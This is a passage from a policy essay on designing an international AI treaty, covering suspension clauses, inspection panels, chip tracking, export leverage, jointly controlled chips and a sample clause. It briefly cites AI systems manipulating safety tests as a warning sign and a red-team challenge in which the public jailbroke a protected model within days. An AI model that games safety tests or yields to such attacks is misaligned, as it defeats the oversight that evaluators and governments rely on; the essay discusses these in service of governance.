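Under a treaty, each government could replace these voluntary promises with legal duties for its own developers. The law could require a licence for large training runs, give inspectors access to data centres and punish violations. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei says he prefers regulation of all American frontier companies because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

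A cap set by law would also largely solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it is not making a private agreement with its competitors. Congress could state in the same law that antitrust rules do not forbid what the law requires.

Passing the law that applies a treaty to private companies can take longer than joining the treaty. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass such a law until October 1998. If quarterly sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they would roughly quadruple over a similar 18-month delay. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by requiring states to have their laws ready before they ratify.

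The law would also have to cover American companies' training runs abroad, or companies could move them to countries outside the treaty. It would also have to replace companies' own policies where the two overlapped. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's AI law and a separate framework of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could still promise more than the law required, but it could no longer use a clause in its own policy to do less.

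The biggest change under a treaty would be who decides whether a reckless competitor's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. Under present policies, a company makes that judgement itself, even when it is losing customers to the competitor. Under a treaty, its government would make the judgement and be accountable for it to the other parties. Governments may be biased in the same direction, because they also want their companies to win, as the naval powers of the 1930s wanted their fleets to. But a government can order all of its developers to stop at the same time, which no single developer can do.

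## How could a suspension clause be written and enforced so that staying out does not pay?

A suspension clause has to specify who can raise the limits, by how much, and how the original limits are restored. The parties also need ways to monitor outsiders and put pressure on them, because wording alone will not bring in a state that gains by staying out.

### Who declares that the trigger has occurred?

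Under the 1930 naval escalator, each party judged for itself whether it needed to exceed the limits. That rule is quick and no rival can block it, but a government that regrets its promise can use it to escape. If the parties must instead decide by consensus, the accused party can veto the finding. The snapback procedure for Iran avoided such a veto by restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. An AI treaty could similarly let a technical body's finding take effect within days unless a large majority of the parties, not counting the accused, voted to reject it.

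The technical body would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a party breaches the cap in one month out of 100. An inspection panel detects 80 per cent of real breaches, but also reports a breach in 5 per cent of the months when everyone complies. Because compliant months are far more common, about six of every seven reports would be false. Setting up three panels and requiring at least two to agree would reduce the number of false reports.

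| Panels that must report a breach | Real breaches reported | False reports in compliant months | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 14% | 7% |
| Two of three | 90% | 0.7% | 56% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 98% |

Two out of three seems the best of these rules, though nearly half the reports would still be false. Real panels would probably do worse, because they would share satellite images and informants and so tend to make the same mistakes.

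A finding can also impose limits instead of lifting them. Wagman (2026) proposes a pact of this kind in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. She thinks the two governments should agree on warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or pause when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance. The limits would take effect before a model reached the dangerous ability itself. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing a growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

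Governments have a reason to overlook signs that would stop their own developers and to exaggerate signs that would free them from limits. A treaty could therefore let one panel order a pause but require two or three to agree before raising a cap. A single panel would order pauses by mistake quite often, so those pauses would have to be short.

Some of Wagman's warning signs would also be easier to check than others. Inspectors can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they would need a company's records and an agreed definition to say what share of the company's research its AI systems perform.

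### How far the limits rise

If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and one party trains a model with 5 × 10^24, a full suspension would let every other party train a model of any size. A proportionate clause would let them train models with up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cancel most of the violator's advantage and still leave a cap in place, as the 1938 protocol did for battleships.

FLOP are an imperfect measure of that advantage. If the violator's methods were three times as efficient as the others', the others would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match its model. A proportionate rise also produces several models at the new level instead of one.

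The parties should keep tracking chips even if the cap is suspended. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of registered chips, tracking newly made ones and finding those already hidden. Finding hidden chips is the hardest, but inspectors need to do it only once, when the agreement begins, if no new chips go untracked afterwards. If a suspension halted registration, they would have to search again. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports for chip sales, chips sold during a three-month gap would make up about a fifth of all the AI computing power ever sold.

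For the same reason, reporting, inspections and export controls should continue during a suspension. During the suspension of New START, Russia and the United States said they were keeping to the limits but stopped inspections. An AI agreement should instead let caps rise while inspections continue, because the parties can lower a cap again but may never find chips that disappeared when there were no inspections.

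### Finke's conditions for ending restraint

A clause that raises a cap in an emergency does not settle when the parties can safely raise it permanently. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that had conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

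Finke judges possible conditions by accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and successful precedent, in that order of importance. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks, since a state without one is more likely to cheat. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition, using evidence they all trust.

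| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
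| Parties set the conditions later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. But nobody has agreed how much progress is enough. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Raising a treaty's cap after the first result would have been premature.

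The other conditions are easier to check but easier to exploit. A party that wanted to keep the cap could secretly cause AI incidents. If the agreement could end only after a particular state joined a global AI project, that state could keep everyone restricted by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends starting with the restrictions and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to research the problem before committing themselves to cuts. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion did, he would apply the limits from the first day.

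A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would need to be released from the agreement before that state catches up. Finke chose four months because one developer finished a frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months.

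That figure depends on the cap. Finke assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use a far smaller facility, perhaps one it already had, and four months would be much too long.

Finke's five-year term also makes it easy for any party to leave. If the agreement lapses when the parties fail to agree, a government that wants to resume training need only reject every proposal. Japan gave notice just in time to end the Washington treaty on the earliest date its text allowed. An automatic two-year extension would make it harder for one party to end the agreement by stalling, though some states might then refuse to sign. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand. A fixed cap would also weaken over the term. If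 the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after five years the cap would allow models with abilities that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start.

An expiry date works better on the suspension than on the agreement. If a suspension raises the limit for only 90 days, the original cap returns unless the parties renew the suspension.

The parties must then decide what to do with the models they trained during the suspension. If the old cap returns with no other conditions, whoever trained the largest model keeps the lead, so everyone will train as much as possible before the deadline. If the higher limit stays, each suspension permanently weakens the agreement, and three fivefold increases would raise the cap to 125 times its original level. Restoring the old cap seems better, with a ban on further training of the new models and a duty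 to keep them in monitored facilities.

### Could inspectors prove a breach?

Governments could start some kinds of monitoring now, while others need hardware that is not ready.

| Evidence | What it can show | Ready now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who owns most AI chips | Yes | Where the chips are |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Yes | Smaller sites |
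| Inspectors at declared data centres | What the chips there are doing | Yes, if governments agree | Undeclared sites |
| Inspectors inside companies | Research plans, code and computing records | Yes, if governments agree | Secret projects elsewhere |
| Controls built into chips | Where each chip is and how its owner uses it | Mid-2027 at the earliest | Older chips |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure built-in controls were at least two years away. For the interim, it recommends a register of chips backed by physical inspections, which are technically feasible today but need political will.

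AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more confident and proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. Most companies already log their experiments, and many record employees' screens, so inspectors would need little new equipment. They could question staff and use AI to search the records for suspicious activity. They could also tell whether a company was using AI to automate its own research, which a satellite could not detect.

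Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators, but admitting a rival government's inspectors would be much harder. AI Frontiers argues that admitting them would change little because states can already steal AI companies' secrets through spies and hackers. This argument probably understates the difference between leaking some secrets and handing over all of them, and MIRI counts leaks as a real drawback of verification.

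Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for such projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with declared data centres, then checking satellite images and electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* shows how much such a search might miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of all the chips, though it was looking for large sites and using public sources.

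Governments that could use intelligence agencies and legally require chips to be declared would find many more. But even a count that was 99 per cent complete would miss about 200,000 chips, and GPT-6 Astra probably needed a little over half that many.

The other difficulty is that satellites may miss smaller data centres. They can reliably spot those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site just under that threshold would still be large enough to break the MIRI draft's cap.

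A clause that requires proof of a secret training run might never take effect. An AI treaty could instead make refusal to cooperate a formal trigger, since inspectors can establish a refusal within hours. Britain and the United States treated Japan's refusal to cooperate as a trigger in practice in 1938. Under such a clause, if a party kept inspectors out of a suspected site for more than a few days, its rivals would no longer be bound by the cap.

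### Making absence expensive

A state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors, so the members have to influence it in other ways. Goldstein and Salib argue that because China will not accept permanent second place, the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat gives China a reason to join only if joining would end the threat.

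The United States could use chip sales in this way. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) suggests releasing Nvidia's H200 chips slowly and using each shipment as leverage. He notes that President Trump seems to have approved the sales without getting anything in return. This leverage will shrink as China's own chips improve. In late 2025 the H200 was about 30 per cent more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and Huawei expected to match it by late 2027.

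Rented computing power is another source of leverage. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power there.

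It is uncertain how much China relies on rented chips. ChinaTalk put them at a fifth of China's AI computing power in that article and at two-fifths in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, also from November. Even a site small enough to need no licence could exceed a low cap, since 760 H100s at full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

Chip-making machines give longer-lasting leverage. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but it has imported less advanced immersion systems. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, says China imported roughly 90 of these a year in 2024 and 2025. He thinks that at that rate it could approach American production of AI chips within a decade. Treaty members could offer to keep selling the machines to states that joined, but those states could later leave the treaty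 with working factories.

For most other countries, market access may matter more than chips. Wagman's *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) proposes copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with expert panels assessing companies and states against shared standards. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model*, the FATF puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" or a "black list", which can reduce the flow of money into them. An AI equivalent might restrict a country's access to advanced models and cloud computing.

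The task force did not have to wait for states to ratify a treaty, and more than 120 countries have adopted its rules on cryptocurrency. But a blacklist would do little to a country with its own models and data centres. Wagman accepts that the United States and China must reach an understanding, and that a wider group such as the G20 would add pressure on other countries.

### Chips that need several governments' permission

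Members could also enforce restraint through hardware, by installing chips that stop working unless several governments approve. The basic component is secure boot, which makes a chip run only software with an approved digital signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the chip's seller normally gives this approval, but that the authority to do so could pass to a verifier chosen by the parties. If the approved software needed a new licence every 30 days, signed by both the United States and China, either government could stop the other's chips within a month by refusing to sign.

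After an ordinary suspension, every party is free to train, but under this arrangement, two governments that withheld their signatures from each other would stop both countries' chips. That is much safer if the danger comes from a race. Stopping the chips would also shut down the AI services that businesses and hospitals use, and a government might be tempted to do this in an unrelated quarrel. The treaty could list the only permitted grounds for refusing, but no wording could force a government to sign.

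Joint control works best against a party that leaves openly with registered chips, although that party might eventually disable the lock on the hardware it holds. Joint control does nothing about hidden chips made before the scheme began. In the worst case, an honest party would stop its own chips while a cheat kept its hidden ones running.

Similar controls could help with outsiders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that members could check how non-members used the chips they bought. A country with no prospect of building frontier models could then get computing power for ordinary purposes without joining. But access to such chips would give a country capable of building frontier models less reason to join.

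### Could the pressure start the race?

A state that is losing access to chips may try to catch up before the restrictions take full effect. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models. It also reports that they think rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off, partly because they have so little computing power. If so, chip controls may make an agreement less attractive to Beijing by making the danger look remote.

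China can also retaliate. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which many industries need, according to Lawfare. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down. Washington has already abandoned such a threat once, so the next one would be less believable. Brown thinks gradual, long-term limits on chip-making machines would be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis.

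Sabotage is riskier. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country revoked inspectors' access, the other could slow it down by restricting supplies, disrupting key suppliers or launching cyberattacks on its training runs, but warns that retaliatory sabotage could spiral into a wider conflict. A government that expected such attacks would also have reason to hide and disperse its chips, which would make later inspections harder.

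*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks to exchanging technical advice and leaving out export controls. This would avoid provocation but leave the United States with nothing to offer in return for a cap.

The objection is strongest against restrictions with no stated end. Under the November rule, officials will decide licences case by case, without published criteria, and the rule does not specify how China could earn relief. An earlier essay in Lawfare points out that a country in second place could fear annihilation if war broke out. Such a government is unlikely to give in to pressure that would keep it in second place, but it might respond to an offer that listed the restrictions members would lift on the day it ratified. Unrestricted chips would be a dangerous reward because they would help the newcomer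 overtake the others if it later cheated. Chips under joint control would be less risky.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration, not a clause from any treaty or proposal. It assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a treaty that enters into force only after the United States and China have both ratified it. A "listed state" is one with enough chips to train a frontier model.

1. This article applies if a party exceeds the cap or keeps inspectors out of a suspected site for 72 hours. It also applies if a listed state outside the agreement trains above the cap, or if a listed state leaves and stops admitting inspectors.
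2. Three inspection panels report within ten days. A finding by two of them takes effect five days later, unless three-quarters of the parties not accused reject it.
3. The other parties may then train models up to the largest size that the panels estimate the state concerned could complete in 90 days.
4. Chip registration, inspections, reporting and export controls continue.
5. The higher limit lapses after 90 days unless the panels renew their finding. Parties must then stop unfinished runs above the cap and keep any larger models they have trained in monitored facilities.
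6. A party may leave on 12 months' notice. Until then it remains bound and open to inspection, and the others sell it no AI chips.

Suppose first that a major power never ratifies. If that power is the United States or China, the treaty does not take effect. This spares any country from restraining itself alone, but it also leaves every country unrestrained, and the suspension clause cannot change that. Requiring both countries to ratify may also be too strict. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could slow down alone and would probably lose only part of its lead, partly because Chinese developers depend on following American models. This conclusion applies to moderate restrictions, such as limits on computing power or on automated research. A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would be much riskier.

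If the absent power is some other listed state, the members' cap stays in place until that state trains above the limit, so it cannot release everyone simply by declining to ratify. But the panels have no right to enter its data centres and can only estimate its training runs from its chips. A site like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, could in theory complete a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An estimate that high would raise the members' limit to 600 times the cap, which is close to a full suspension.

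Suppose a party secretly builds a site with 10,000 H100s. The site could pass the cap before anyone noticed, so the clause does not prevent the breach. Even if inspectors asked for access on the first day of training, the other parties might wait 18 days for the higher limit, and by then the site could have reached 15 times the cap. The site would still be far from the frontier, because a model like GPT-6 Astra takes more than ten times as many chips. The other parties would therefore have time to respond to a small hidden site, but they might not if the party had hidden 200,000 chips.

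A party that gives notice of withdrawal stays under inspection for a year and gets no new chips, so it can't gain a secret head start. At recent growth rates, its share of the world's computing power would fall by 60 per cent over that year. If it then shuts out inspectors, the others can train larger models after the panels report. If it shuts them out as soon as it gives notice, that would trigger the clause within 18 days. These terms would put real pressure on China but very little on the United States. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and design the best ones, so if the United States left, a ban on chip sales would hurt the remaining members more.

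Finally, an alarm may be false. If the accused party admits inspectors promptly and they find an ordinary warehouse, the cap stays where it is. If two panels are wrong, the higher limit lapses after 90 days, but by then several parties may have trained models far above the cap. Inspectors can monitor those models but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. A government that wanted such a model would have a reason to give the panels false evidence. Drafters could require a second inspection before anyone trained above the cap, but if the alarm was real, the violator would keep training while the others waited.
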